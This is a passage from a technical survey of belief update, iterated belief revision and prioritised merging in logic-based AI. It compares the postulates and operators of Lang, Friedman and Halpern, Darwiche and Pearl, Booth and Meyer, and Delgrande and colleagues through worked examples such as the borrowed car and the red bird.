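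Lang's other example is shorter. The agent believes that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and that whoever is there tends to stay. It then sees Bob going out. Bob must have been in the office to leave it, so Alice was not there, and the office is now empty. Update by "Bob is not in" cannot produce this conclusion:

1. The belief state is {Alice only, Bob only}. By U8 the agent must update each world separately and pool the results.
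2. In "Alice only" it is already true that Bob is not in. By U2 this world stays as it is.
3. In "Bob only" the report is false. The nearest world in which it is true is "neither".
4. The pooled result is {Alice only, neither}. The agent knows that Bob is not in and has no opinion about Alice.

To conclude that the office is empty, the agent would have to update "Alice only" to "neither" as well. As Lang notes, that would make sense only if Bob's absence caused Alice to leave. With dated sentences, the agent learns that Bob is in at time 1 and out at time 2. Bob's presence at time 1 rules out "Alice only", and since people tend to stay where they are, Alice is still out at time 2.

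Without dates, the agent also cannot distinguish seeing Bob leave from finding that he is out. If the agent only finds Bob absent at time 2, and people tend to stay where they are, the simplest explanation is that Bob was never in, so Alice is in the office. This is the opposite of the conclusion above, so Lang's remark in a footnote that the conclusion would be the same in both cases appears to be a mistake.

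A defender of update can reply that dates are not strictly necessary. The agent could first revise by "Bob is in", which leaves the single world "Bob only", and then update by "Bob is not in", which gives "neither". This works only if somebody splits the sighting into two reports and assigns the right operation to each.

Lang traces both failures to U8. An observation at time 2 rules out some worlds at time 2. Because the world at one time depends on the world just before, the observation should also rule out some worlds at time 1, along with whatever those worlds would have led to. An agent using update cannot reason backwards like this. Lang finds that the sentence in an update could be an ordinary observation only if the world's states at different times were unrelated. The agent would then have to forget everything it knew and believe only the latest report.

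### Update as an action that nobody observes

Lang takes the sentence in an update to describe the effect of an action rather than an observation, as with an order to a robot that does not report back. Many actions have both a physical effect and an effect on what the agent knows. Tossing a coin may change which side is up, and looking at the coin then reveals which side it is. An update has only the physical effect, so the agent can work out its new beliefs as soon as it decides to act, and it learns nothing more by waiting for the action to finish.

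Researchers who study planning call this calculation progression. If R(*w*) is the set of worlds that an action can lead to from world *w*, then

beliefs after the action = the worlds in R(*w*), found for each world *w* of the belief state and pooled.

This is the same rule as U8. It is sound for predicting what an action will do, and it ignores observations because a prediction does not involve any.

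As the coin toss showed, not every action is an update. To be an update, an action must be possible in every world, so R(*w*) is never empty, and repeating it must change nothing, so it leaves every world in R(*w*) unchanged. Lang proves that any action meeting both conditions corresponds to updating by some sentence, with some operator that satisfies U1 to U8.

The conditions are necessary because U3 guarantees that every update has a result, U1 makes the sentence true in that result, and U2 leaves unchanged any world where the sentence is already true. To show that they are sufficient, Lang chooses a sentence that is true in exactly the worlds the action leaves unchanged. For each other world *w*, Lang then orders the worlds by closeness to *w*, with *w* itself first and the members of R(*w*) next.

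A coin shows how restrictive this is. There are two worlds, heads and tails, and from each an action can lead to heads, to tails, or to either. That makes nine actions that are always possible. Only three are updates: leaving the coin alone, making sure it shows heads, and making sure it shows tails. Turning the coin over is not an update, because doing it again would turn it back.

Friedman and Halpern show why it matters whether a change is possible in every world. Suppose an agent thinks that Mr Bond may be dead and then sees him alive. A world in which Bond is dead cannot change into one in which he is alive, so the agent must discard the worlds in which he was dead, and U8 no longer holds. An agent that knows even one kind of change is irreversible can therefore learn about the past from an observation.

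### The borrowed car

Friedman and Halpern credit Craig Boutilier with a story that shows what goes wrong when observations are spread over time. A woman parks her car outside her house with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, she finds the car where she left it, then notices that the tank is no longer full. If her husband also has keys, he may have borrowed the car while she was indoors. If the car has leaked before, she may suspect another leak.

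Let K be her beliefs when she parks. An agent using update would proceed as follows:

| Time | What she observes | Her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She parks the car with a full tank. | K |
| 2 | She is indoors and observes nothing about the car. | K, by U2 |
| 3 | The car is where she left it, as she already believed. | K, by U2 |
| 4 | The tank is not full. | K ⋄ "the tank is not full" |

In one possible history, her husband takes the car at time 2 and brings it back by time 3. In another, nothing happens until time 3, and then the fuel disappears for no known reason before time 4. The two first differ at time 2, when the car is taken only in the first. Staying put is the smaller change, so the prior for update makes the second history more plausible, however strange its later events are. The agent must conclude that the fuel disappeared between times 3 and 4, while the car was in front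 of her.

Friedman and Halpern concede that this is partly a product of their model. Postulates U1 to U8 do not refer to histories, and the missing fuel might have a different explanation under another prior that satisfies them. But one part of the problem does not depend on the prior. The woman has the same beliefs at time 3 as at time 1, so the update must change them in the same way at both times. She has to react as if she had checked the tank a moment after parking, when nobody could have borrowed the car.

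Being wrong about *when* the fuel went matters even in a knowledge base without dates, which cannot record the time, because the explanation also affects beliefs about the present. If her husband drove the car, the mileage has gone up, but after the update she will believe that the fuel simply disappeared and the mileage is unchanged.

Dating the sentences does not solve the problem by itself, because the same prior still makes the same history most plausible. The agent needs a prior that ranks whole histories by how surprising they are, so that one ordinary trip can be more plausible than one inexplicable loss. Such priors are hard to write down because, as Friedman and Halpern note, even two possible worlds give uncountably many histories. They suggest borrowing the Markov assumption from probability theory, so that the plausibility of a change from one world to another does not depend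 on earlier changes. The designer then has to grade each kind of change only once.

### The case for keeping update

The borrowed car is a problem for update because the result depends only on the agent's current beliefs. The same property saves memory and computation, since a program can overwrite its current beliefs without keeping a record of earlier ones. A knowledge base that instead dates each of twenty basic sentences daily for a year has 7,300 dated sentences to reason about.

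Friedman and Halpern also prove that an agent whose beliefs are correct before a change will still have correct beliefs after the update, provided the report is detailed enough that no world in which it is true is nearer to the old world than the new actual world is. They think databases may plausibly meet this condition, for example when clerks record every change fully as it happens, but they find it less reasonable for AI systems that have to reason about actions. Unlike a database kept by such clerks, the woman with the car received no report when the change took place.

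A different argument for update concerns what "near" means. Lang distinguishes worlds that are easy to reach from worlds that an agent finds plausible, following *Revision vs. Update* (Peppas, Nayak and colleagues, 1996). On this view, nearness in update is a fact about the world, while in revision it depends on the agent's opinions.

A total order of histories has to rank changes in the world against errors in the reports. The inventory of 1 March and the caretaker's sighting of 10 March may conflict because the porters moved the table or because the clerk typed the wrong number. To rank these histories, the manager must compare how often porters move tables with how often the clerk makes mistakes. The manager can skip this comparison and simply update only if he knows that the porters moved the table. If he updates without knowing this, he is assuming without any evidence that the clerk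 was right.

Friedman and Halpern's model requires every observation to be true, so a mistaken inventory entry cannot be an observation. For unreliable sensors, their paper *Belief Revision: A Critique* suggests treating the reading as the observation and distinguishing it from the state of the world. The manager would then store "the inventory lists the table in office 1", which is true even if the clerk made a mistake.

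### Two properties that separate the operations

Peppas and colleagues also proved that for any one consistent set of beliefs and any revision operator, there is an update operator that gives the same result for every report. This result, which Bonanno (2024) restates in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, brings the two operations closer together.

Such an operator is easy to construct from the plausibility order that the revision operator uses for these beliefs. Each world in the belief state gets its own copy of the order, with that world moved to the top. If the report is true in some worlds of the belief state, those worlds stay where they are and the others move to them. If it is true in none, every world moves to the most plausible worlds in which the report holds. In both cases, the pooled result is the same as for revision.

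This is consistent with the proof that no single operator can perform both revision and update. That proof applies one operator to two different belief states, whereas the orders constructed here are tailored to one belief state and may give the wrong answer for another.

Becher (1995), in *Unified Semantics for Revision and Update or the Theory of Lazy Update*, worked in the opposite direction and built a revision operator from the distances used in update. In Becher's example, somebody moving into a new office knows only that there are ants now if and only if there were ants before. The newcomer then finds an ant. Under revision, the newcomer concludes that there were ants before. Update leaves this open, because the office may have had no ants until some came for the leftovers of yesterday's party.

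Becher's "lazy update" measures how far a world *w* is from the whole belief state K:

distance from K to *w* = the smallest distance to *w* from any world in K.

Of the worlds where the report is true, the agent then keeps only those at the smallest distance. Worlds in K are at distance 0, so if the report is true in some of them, the agent keeps only those and assumes that nothing has changed. Becher proved that lazy update satisfies all the AGM postulates. When K is consistent, lazy update keeps only worlds that ordinary update would also keep.

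This shows that revision *can* use distances between worlds that measure physical change, but not that it should. The clerk's likely typing errors don't depend on how far the porters carry tables. In *Analytic AGM Revision*, Areces and Becher (2012) extended the construction to languages with infinitely many basic sentences. They stress that it matches AGM revision only for one fixed set of beliefs. The AGM postulates barely constrain how revisions of different sets of beliefs should be related, so the full match requires two further postulates.

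Bonanno identifies exactly what must be added to update to obtain revision. In Bonanno's example, an agent stands outside two rooms, A and B. Each has a light that comes on when something moves in the room and stays on until somebody switches it off. The agent believes the lights are either both on or both off. If nobody has entered either room and a photograph shows that the light in B is on, the agent should conclude that both lights are on. If the agent instead sees a robot enter B, the light there must now be on, but the light in A may be on or off.

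For each world, Bonanno's model selects the nearest worlds in which the report is true. The starting world "both off" is the one that matters here. For revision, the nearest world to it with the light on in room B must be "both on". For update, it is "only B on". Bonanno shows that update with total orders becomes AGM revision when nearness has two additional properties:

- If the report is true in some worlds of the belief state, those worlds are nearer to every world in the belief state than any world outside it.
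- Suppose that some of the worlds selected for a report X also make a sentence Y true. Then the worlds selected for "X and Y" must come from among them, whichever world of the belief state the agent starts from.

The lights illustrate the first property. The second explains the earlier example, in which the agent knows that exactly one of the book and the newspaper is on the floor, and that the magazine is not. Let X be "the magazine is on the floor" and Y be "the book is on the floor". For X, the agent selects the worlds "book and magazine" and "newspaper and magazine", and Y is true only in the first. When it learns "X and Y", the agent must therefore select "book and magazine", even if it starts from the world with the newspaper on the floor. This is why revision rules out the newspaper and update does not.

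Bonanno accepts that Katsuno and Mendelzon's examples show that neither property should be a general requirement on update. Both properties make nearness depend on what the agent believes, but physical change does not depend on those beliefs. When a robot enters room B, for example, the light in room A stays as it was, whatever the agent outside believed about the two lights.

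## The view that the newest report should prevail

Revision and update both obey the success postulate, so an agent that uses either one always believes the last report it receives. When several reports conflict, the order in which they arrive can decide what the agent ends up believing, even if nothing in the world has changed.

Suppose two clerks walked round the building at noon on 1 March. One writes to the manager that the table was in office 1 at that moment, and the other writes that it was not. Let A be "the table was in office 1 at noon on 1 March", and let ¬A mean "not A". Whatever the manager believed beforehand, postulate R1 requires

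(K ∘ A) ∘ ¬A ⊨ ¬A, and (K ∘ ¬A) ∘ A ⊨ A.

The manager therefore agrees with whichever clerk's message he opens last. If five more clerks had confirmed A before he opened a message denying it, he would still believe ¬A, because R1 does not depend on how many reports came before. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, call this principle "primacy of update", where "update" means new information.

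### The case for the newest report

Defenders of the principle trust the newest report for reasons other than recency itself. According to Jin and Thielscher, the founders of AGM assumed that new evidence is more reliable than the beliefs it contradicts. On Gärdenfors's account, an agent revises by a sentence only after accepting it, so the agent has weighed the report before revision begins.

Friedman and Halpern find this reasonable but warn that seeing something is often not enough to accept it. They imagine a scientist who believes heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The scientist drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One such experiment will probably not overturn the belief, although repeated ones may. If a report must pass such a demanding test before it is accepted, then it should be believed because it passed the test,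 regardless of its date.

In Friedman and Halpern's model of histories, where observations are always true, an agent should believe its latest observation and all the earlier ones. Two true observations of the same moment cannot contradict each other, so assuming that observations are true justifies the success postulate only where there is no conflict.

Preferring the newest report is easier to justify when later reports tend to be better. Schwind and Konieczny, in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, suggest the succession of scientific theories and the learning of science at school as examples. Teachers often start with a simple account and correct it in later years, so a pupil who trusts the later lesson is usually right. Schwind and Konieczny think everyday life is different, because newer information need not be more credible.

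Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, defended recency with a murder case. Suppose we believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed the murder, then get persuasive evidence that John did it, and later persuasive evidence that Mary did. They argue that we should conclude both were involved, because the two pieces of evidence conflict only if there was a single murderer, and that belief is older. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, reply that this assumes newer information should outrank older information, which they say is not always true.

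### Why the plausibility order has to change too

The AGM postulates determine what an agent believes after one report. The most plausible worlds in which the report is true become the agent's new belief state and rank first in its new plausibility order. The postulates do not determine how the remaining worlds are ranked, but the agent needs that ranking as soon as another report contradicts its new beliefs.

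The belief state does not determine the missing part, since agents with the same beliefs can rank the other worlds differently, as Abe and Bob did. Even a report of something the agent already believes can affect a later revision. In an example from Friedman and Halpern, an agent believes both *p* and *q*, but *q* more firmly, so it would give up *p* on learning that they are not both true. If it first hears *p* again, its beliefs stay the same, but its ranking of the worlds may change so that it holds *p* more firmly and gives up *q* instead.

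Darwiche and Pearl argued that the AGM postulates do too little to preserve conditional beliefs, which are beliefs about what the agent would think if it learned something else. Their operators therefore revise the agent's whole epistemic state, which consists of its beliefs and whatever determines how it will revise them. For the operators below, the epistemic state is just the plausibility order.

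This approach requires a weaker version of R4. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's version, two agents with the same beliefs must respond to a report in the same way. Darwiche and Pearl require this only of agents in the same epistemic state, so two agents who reached the same beliefs by different routes may respond differently.

Let E be an epistemic state, E ∘ A the state after revision by A, and Bel(E) the agent's beliefs in state E. The sign ⊭ means "does not imply". Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates to AGM, each equivalent to a condition on the order of worlds.

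| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Effect of report A on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If B ⊨ A, then Bel(E ∘ A ∘ B) ≡ Bel(E ∘ B) | If the later report implies the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. | Worlds where A is true keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If B ⊨ ¬A, then Bel(E ∘ A ∘ B) ≡ Bel(E ∘ B) | If the later report contradicts the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. | Worlds where A is false keep their order among themselves. |
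| C3 | If Bel(E ∘ B) ⊨ A, then Bel(E ∘ A ∘ B) ⊨ A | If B alone would lead the agent to believe A, the agent still believes A after learning A and then B. | A world where A is true stays above any world where A is false that it was already above. |
| C4 | If Bel(E ∘ B) ⊭ ¬A, then Bel(E ∘ A ∘ B) ⊭ ¬A | If B alone would not lead the agent to reject A, learning A first does not make it do so. | A world where A is true does not fall below a world where A is false if it was level with it or above it. |

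Together, the postulates allow a report to change the order only by raising worlds where the report is true relative to worlds where it is false. The postulates do not fix how far those worlds rise, and the three best-known operators differ on this.

### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

Chandler and Booth (2019), in *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity*, define all three by what a report A does to the order:

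- **Natural revision** moves the most plausible worlds where A is true to the top and leaves the rest in their old order.
- **Restrained revision** does the same, and also breaks every tie among the remaining worlds in favour of those where A is true.
- **Lexicographic revision** moves every world where A is true above every world where A is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

Researchers usually credit natural revision to Craig Boutilier, who came to the subject in *Sequences of Revisions* (1992) through nested conditionals such as "if A, then if B, then C". Lexicographic revision is associated with Abhaya Nayak, and Booth and Meyer introduced restrained revision.

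Darwiche and Pearl's best-known example shows how they differ. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird, and as it comes closer we see that it is red. A bird expert then examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. Should we still believe that it is red?

The four worlds are "both" (a red bird), "bird only", "red only" and "neither". In the table, > means "more plausible than" and = means "tied with". The agent starts with no opinion, so all four worlds are tied. The last two rows show alternative third reports.

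| Reports so far | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | both = bird only = red only = neither | both = bird only = red only = neither | both = bird only = red only = neither |
| bird | both = bird only > red only = neither | both = bird only > red only = neither | both = bird only > red only = neither |
| bird, red | both > bird only > red only = neither | both > bird only > red only > neither | both > red only > bird only > neither |
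| bird, red, not a bird | red only = neither > both > bird only | red only > both > bird only > neither | red only > neither > both > bird only |
| bird, red, not both red and a bird | bird only > both > red only = neither | bird only > both > red only > neither | red only > bird only > neither > both |

After two reports, the agent believes that the animal is a red bird under all three operators, but the operators produce different orders. If the agent then learns that the animal is not a bird, it must choose between "red only" and "neither". Natural revision ranked these equally, so the agent no longer has an opinion about the colour. The other two operators ranked "red only" higher, so the agent still believes that the animal is red.

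The other third report, "not both red and a bird", means that at least one of the first two reports was wrong. With lexicographic revision, the agent keeps the second report and believes that the animal is red but not a bird. With natural or restrained revision, the agent keeps the first and believes that the animal is a bird but not red. This is because the first report made "bird only" more plausible than "red only", and under these two operators the second report doesn't reverse that order.

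Only lexicographic revision applies the preference for recent reports throughout. With the other two operators, the newest report beats all earlier ones, but among those earlier reports an older one can beat a more recent one. Booth and Meyer quote Hans Rott's complaint that natural revision accepts the latest report without reservation while the one before it is "treated with utter disrespect". In the murder case, only lexicographic revision leads to Darwiche and Pearl's conclusion, while the other two lead the agent to conclude that Mary acted alone.

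Chandler and Booth proved that these three operators are the only ones that satisfy C1 to C4 and some further conditions. The further conditions require the new order of any two worlds to depend only on their old order and on whether the report is true in each, except when either is among the most plausible worlds where the report is true. Without this exception, only lexicographic revision would qualify.

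### The independence postulate

Natural revision satisfies C1 to C4, so those postulates do not prevent the agent from forgetting the animal's colour. Jin and Thielscher trace the problem to a hidden dependence between beliefs. They say that one belief depends on another if the agent would give up the first on learning that the second is false. Nothing connects an animal's colour with whether it is a bird, but after natural revision by "red", the belief that it is red depends on the belief that it is a bird.

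To avoid this, the agent has to acquire a conditional belief when it sees the colour, namely that the animal is red even if it is not a bird. C1 to C4 never require an agent to acquire such a belief. Jin and Thielscher therefore add an independence postulate, which Booth and Meyer proposed separately:

If Bel(E ∘ B) ⊭ ¬A, then Bel(E ∘ A ∘ B) ⊨ A.

Under this postulate, an agent that learns A and then B must still believe A if B alone would not lead the agent to reject A. In terms of worlds, if a world where A is true was level with or above one where A is false, revision by A must put it strictly above. Seeing red must therefore break the tie between "red only" and "neither". The postulate implies both C3 and C4. Restrained and lexicographic revision satisfy it, but natural revision does not.

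Independence does not settle the case where the earlier reports conflict. An agent that has learned only "bird" and then "not both red and a bird" concludes that the animal is not red. The postulate's condition therefore fails, and the agent may keep either the older report or the newer one.

Jin and Thielscher also designed an operator that lets the strength of the reports decide. It uses a ranking function, which gives each world a whole number measuring how surprising it would be, with 0 for no surprise. When a report A of strength *m* arrives, the agent changes the ranks as follows:

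- new rank = old rank − the lowest old rank of any world where A is true, for each world where A is true
- new rank = old rank + *m*, for each world where A is false

Suppose all four worlds start at rank 0, and "bird" and "red" each have strength 1. After both reports, "both" has rank 0, "bird only" and "red only" have rank 1, and "neither" has rank 2. If the agent now learns "not both red and a bird", it believes that exactly one of the earlier reports was right but has no view on which. If "red" had strength 2, "bird only" would have rank 2 and the agent would keep believing "red". Likewise, it would keep believing "bird" if that were the stronger report. The agent still always believes the last report, but the dates of the earlier reports no longer matter here.

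### The objection to C2

C2 is the most disputed of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. The standard counterexample, from Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, concerns an electric circuit with an adder and a multiplier. An agent that knows nothing about the circuit learns that the adder and the multiplier are both working. Someone then says that the adder is not working. There seems to be no reason to stop believing that the multiplier works, but C2 requires it:

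1. Let A be "the adder and the multiplier are working" and B be "the adder is not working". B contradicts A.
2. By C2, the agent must end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had learned only B.
3. An agent that had learned only B would have no opinion about the multiplier.

All three operators give this result because they satisfy C2. Schwind and Konieczny quote Daniel Lehmann's more general version of the objection. Suppose an agent learns a long list of facts as one sentence, *a* and *b* and so on to *z*, and then learns that the sentence is false. The agent should discard the whole list if the source has turned out to be unreliable, but if new information has merely contradicted the list, perhaps only one item is wrong and the agent should keep most of the others. Lehmann concluded that the two situations need different postulates. C2 suits the case where the source is unreliable,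 and an agent that always applies it assumes that any error discredits the whole report.

Jin and Thielscher reply that C2 is meant for reports that form a single unit. If the agent had learned "the adder is working" and "the multiplier is working" one after the other, the independence postulate would preserve its belief about the multiplier. They also point out that C2 is the only one of the four postulates that requires an agent to retain old beliefs. Dalal's forgetful agent, which discards all its old beliefs whenever a report contradicts any of them, satisfies C1, C3 and C4 as well as the AGM postulates. Suppose this agent knows that the table is in office 1 or office 2, learns that it is in office 1, and then learns that it is not. It no longer has any idea where the table is, whereas an agent that satisfies C2 would sensibly conclude that the table is in office 2.

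In *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, Chandler and Booth (2025) discuss two ways to repair the postulate. Samir Chopra and colleagues proposed one of them, which applies the postulate only when the later report is the exact negation of the earlier one. This solves the multiplier case but not Lehmann's list, where the later report is the exact negation.

The other, which James Delgrande and Yi Jin proposed, treats the news about the circuit as a set of two reports that arrive together. Chandler and Booth find this plausible and suggest a version of C2 for such sets, which preserves the order only among worlds where every report in the set is false. In the circuit example, that leaves the agent free to prefer worlds where only the adder has failed. Someone must still decide how to divide the news into reports. An inspector's form that reads "everything works" may record a dozen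 separate checks in one sentence.

### Which orders an agent can reach

Postulates constrain what an agent does with particular reports. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) proposes also judging operators by their abilities, meaning which plausibility orders an agent can reach through some sequence of reports. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision share the same abilities among those Liberatore lists, five of which are shown here.

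| Ability | What some sequence of reports can achieve | Do the three operators have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | Turn "no opinion" into any order | yes |
| Damascan | Reverse any order completely | yes |
| Equating | Make any two worlds tie, whatever their old order | no |
| Dogmatic | Put any chosen worlds at the top and tie all the others below | no |
| Amnesic | Return from any order to "no opinion" | no |

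A designer can use the first ability to enter a starting order as a list of reports, each describing one group of tied worlds, from the least plausible group to the most. For example, the reports "not a bird", "a red bird" and "a bird that is not red" produce the order bird only > both > red only = neither. The method works with all three operators.

The three operators lack the equating ability because they can split a group of tied worlds but never merge two groups. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (Liberatore, 2021) uses the example of a truck full of parrots crashing nearby to show that ties can be the right response to news. After the crash, someone walking in the area is as likely to come across a red bird as a local one. An agent that previously ranked local birds above red ones cannot reach this tie with any of the three operators.

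No operator can be amnesic if it satisfies the success postulate and ignores reports that are true in every world. If a series of reports leaves an agent with no opinion, every world is at the top of the agent's order. The success postulate requires the last report to be true in all the top worlds, so it is true in every world. The operator ignores such a report, so the agent already had no opinion before receiving it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier report, so the agent had no opinion from the start.

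An agent can reach more plausibility orders by combining revision operators than by using one alone. Full meet revision moves the most plausible worlds where the report is true to the top and ties all the others. Unlike lexicographic revision, it can therefore create ties, but only lexicographic revision of the two can reverse every order. Liberatore notes that an agent with both operators can reach every order except "no opinion".

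Reaching an order is a weak test, however, because it may take a sequence of reports that nobody would send. Liberatore raises this problem for another operator, severe revision, which can reach almost every order. In the proof, the agent first discards all its beliefs, even when the target order differs only slightly from its current one.

### Different reports, different operators

Booth and Meyer describe a case in which a third report forces a choice between two earlier ones, and the newer of the two should be given up. Visitors to a wildlife park see a creature that is clearly red, but they are too far away to tell whether it is a bird. Someone who knows the area tells them that, since it is red, it must be a bird. The creature then comes closer, and they see that it is not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the visitors must keep the rule "if it is red, it is a bird" and conclude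 that the creature is not red. Booth and Meyer think the visitors should trust what they saw and give up the rule, as they would under restrained revision.

Jin and Thielscher object to lexicographic revision with a similar story. Alice grew up believing that liars are not good people. After a date with Bob she decides that he is good, and then a reliable friend tells her that he is a liar. Lexicographic revision requires her to keep believing that Bob is good and abandon what her parents taught her. Jin and Thielscher think it at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about Bob.

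Booth and Meyer then change the wildlife park story so that lexicographic revision gives the better answer. In the new version, the creature only seemed red, an expert on birds supplies the rule, and somebody standing closer reports that it is not a bird. The visitors should now keep the rule and decide that they were mistaken about the colour. The two versions have the same sentences in the same order and differ only in the quality of the sources, so no operator that receives just the sentences can give the right answer in both.

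Restrained revision can also preserve an old belief despite evidence that should overturn it. Suppose a teacher believes that one of the boys in a class won a mathematics competition. Each boy in turn says that either he or one of the girls won, and the teacher trusts them all. If there are at least two boys and only one winner, a girl must have won. With restrained revision, the teacher instead concludes that the last boy to speak won, because no single statement contradicts the original belief that a boy did. With lexicographic revision, the teacher correctly concludes that a girl won.

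Even natural revision has its uses. In a story by Liberatore, a friend tells a hunter that there is a strange bird in a thicket, and the village postman says that he saw something red there. The hunter throws stones into the thicket, nothing flies out, and he concludes that there is no bird and that both men were joking. The reports and their order are the same as in the red bird example, but here the hunter has no reason to keep believing that something red is in the thicket, and natural revision removes that belief.

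The hunter then hears feathers rustling in the thicket, so perhaps the two men were telling the truth. If he had deleted their reports, he would now believe only that there is a bird. But natural revision left "both" above "bird only" in the table, so he again believes that the bird is red.

A policeman has also told the hunter that hunting red animals is forbidden. This is a general rule from a reliable source, and it should hold however the hunter's other beliefs change. Liberatore therefore recommends lexicographic revision for the policeman's report and natural revision for the news that there is no bird. Booth and Meyer likewise conclude that in most cases an agent should not use the same operator every time.

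A program can mix operators by storing the sequence of reports, each labelled with its operator. It does not need to store the plausibility order, which would be far too large for more than a few basic sentences. Liberatore gives an algorithm that works out the resulting beliefs for ten kinds of belief change, starting from no information. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, not counting calls to a program that tests sentences for consistency.

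Liberatore treats the choice of labels as a separate problem and says only that it depends on the information and how the agent obtained it. Booth and Meyer mention the context, the source and how strongly the agent holds its beliefs as factors. They suggest adding more information to the epistemic state so that it determines which operator to use, but concede that the agent would then need a rule for revising that information too.

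## The view that reliability should decide and order of arrival should not

An agent can record how reliable each report is and then combine all the reports, regardless of the order they arrived in, instead of choosing an operator for each one. Delgrande and colleagues argue for this with an example. Someone who missed a party finds three messages on an answering machine, each from a friend giving an independent account of the party. The order of the messages is irrelevant because the friends could just as easily have called in a different order.

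Older reports can deserve more weight. Other things being equal, a historian may prefer an early account of an ancient event to a late one, because the earlier author was closer to the event and so probably more accurate. Delgrande and colleagues accept that recency is a reasonable guide when the world changes. They also accept that later reports are sometimes more reliable in a static world, but they think a general theory should not assume that they are.

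Order can still matter when an operator gives up the success postulate. Schwind and Konieczny describe a shopper, Yuko, who asks her friends about two products. Agathe recommends one, Betty recommends the other, and then three more friends advise against both. Suppose Yuko uses an improvement operator, which makes a report only slightly more plausible each time she hears it, so she may need to hear it several times before she believes it. With one such operator, she decides that neither product is worth buying. If the three critics had replied first, she would have decided that both were.

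One problem is that a plausibility order does not record how much evidence supports it. Suppose *p* is the only basic sentence. An agent that has heard *p* once and an agent that has heard it five times both rank the world where *p* is true above the world where it is false. If each now hears "not *p*" from an equally reliable source, the agent with one report should have no opinion, and the agent with five should still believe *p*. Schwind and Konieczny therefore store either the full list of reports or a ranking function, whose numbers can grow with each repetition.

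### General knowledge and evidence about one case

According to Delgrande and colleagues, research on iterated revision has mixed up two uses of a plausibility order.

An order can express fixed background knowledge about what usually happens. Suppose the manager knows that tables leaving office 1 usually go to storage and occasionally to office 2. He learns for certain that a table is no longer in office 1, so he expects it to be in storage. If he then learns for certain that it isn't there either, he combines the two facts, applies the same order and concludes that it is in office 2. The order has not changed, because news about one table does not alter where tables usually go. Since the observations are all certain, they cannot contradict each other, and there is nothing to merge. On this view, postulates C1 to C4, which govern changes to the order, have little relevance.

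An order can also sum up uncertain evidence about one particular case, such as where the table was at noon on 1 March. Two clerks' contradictory letters and the manager's earlier beliefs are all evidence about this. Each new item should change the order. But the items are all evidence of the same kind, so arriving last doesn't make one more likely to be right, and they should be merged.

Delgrande and colleagues set aside the further problem of how to revise the background knowledge itself. The manager would face this problem if he learned that porters now usually take tables to the canteen.

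### A base of graded reports

Prioritised merging starts from a list of grades

σ = ⟨σ(1), σ(2), …, σ(*n*)⟩,

where σ(*i*) contains the reports of grade *i*, and *n* is the most reliable grade. Each report must be consistent by itself, but different reports may conflict. A grade may be empty or contain several reports, including repetitions of the same one. Only the order of the grades matters, so changing grades 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 5 and 90 would make no difference.

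The list includes the agent's old beliefs as reports with their own grades. The agent can therefore reject a new report that conflicts with better-supported old beliefs, which the success postulate would not allow. Iterated revision is the special case in which each report has a different grade and the grades follow the order of arrival.

A report's reliability is distinct from the probability of its sentence. "The table and the lamp were both in office 1" can never be more probable than "the lamp was in office 1", but it can still be the more reliable report if it comes from a barcode scan and the shorter sentence comes from a passer-by.

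### Four ways to merge

Delgrande and colleagues compare four operators from earlier research:

- **Best-out** finds the lowest grade *k* such that all reports of grade *k* and above are consistent together. The agent believes those reports and ignores everything below.
- **Discrimin** compares consistent selections of reports. One selection beats another if, at the highest grade where they differ, it contains all of the other's reports and at least one more. The agent believes that at least one of the unbeaten selections is entirely true.
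- **Leximin** works in the same way but counts. One selection beats another if it contains more reports at the highest grade where their numbers differ.
- **Linear merging** applies when each grade holds one report. The agent goes through the reports from the most reliable to the least, accepts each one that is consistent with those already accepted, and skips the others.

Two small examples separate them.

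| Reports | Best-out | Discrimin | Leximin | Linear merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* (grade 1), ¬*a* (grade 2), *a* (grade 3) | *a* | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* |
| *p*, ¬*p* and ¬*p* (all grade 1) | no opinion | no opinion | ¬*p* | does not apply |

In the top row, let *a* be "the table was in office 1" and *b* be "the lamp was in the canteen". The reports of grades 2 and 3 conflict, so best-out keeps only grade 3. It drops the lamp report, which is unrelated to the conflict, only because its grade is lower. Linear merging accepts *a*, skips ¬*a* and then accepts *b*. Discrimin and leximin agree with linear merging when each grade holds one report.

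In the bottom row, the largest consistent selections are the single report of *p* and the two reports of ¬*p*. Neither contains the other, so discrimin does not decide between them, while leximin accepts ¬*p* because more reports support it. That is sensible if the reports are independent, as the friends' accounts of the party are. But if one clerk copied another's letter, leximin counts the same evidence twice.

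Grades also resolve Booth and Meyer's two wildlife park stories. In the first, the visitors clearly see that the creature is red, so "red" should get grade 2. The local's rule "if it is red, it is a bird" should get grade 1, and the later close sighting "not a bird" grade 3. Linear merging then accepts "not a bird" and "red" and rejects the rule. In the second, the visitors have only an impression of the colour and a bird expert supplies the rule, so the rule should get grade 2 and "red" grade 1. The visitors then keep the rule and conclude that the creature is not red.

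### Prioritised monotonicity

Let M(*i*) be the agent's beliefs after merging all reports of grade *i* and above. The central postulate of Delgrande and colleagues, prioritised monotonicity, requires that for every grade *i* below the top,

M(*i*) ⊨ M(*i* + 1).

In words, less reliable reports can add beliefs but can never remove a belief that more reliable reports support. All four operators satisfy this. Their other main postulates are:

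- Consistency: the merged beliefs are consistent.
- Optimism: if all the reports are consistent together, the agent believes them all.
- Right associativity: merging all the grades above *i* into a single report, and then merging that report with grade *i*, gives the same beliefs as merging everything at once.

Best-out violates right associativity. In the example with *a* and *b*, merging grades 2 and 3 gives *a*, and merging *a* with *b* then gives both. Best-out applied to all three reports at once gives only *a*.

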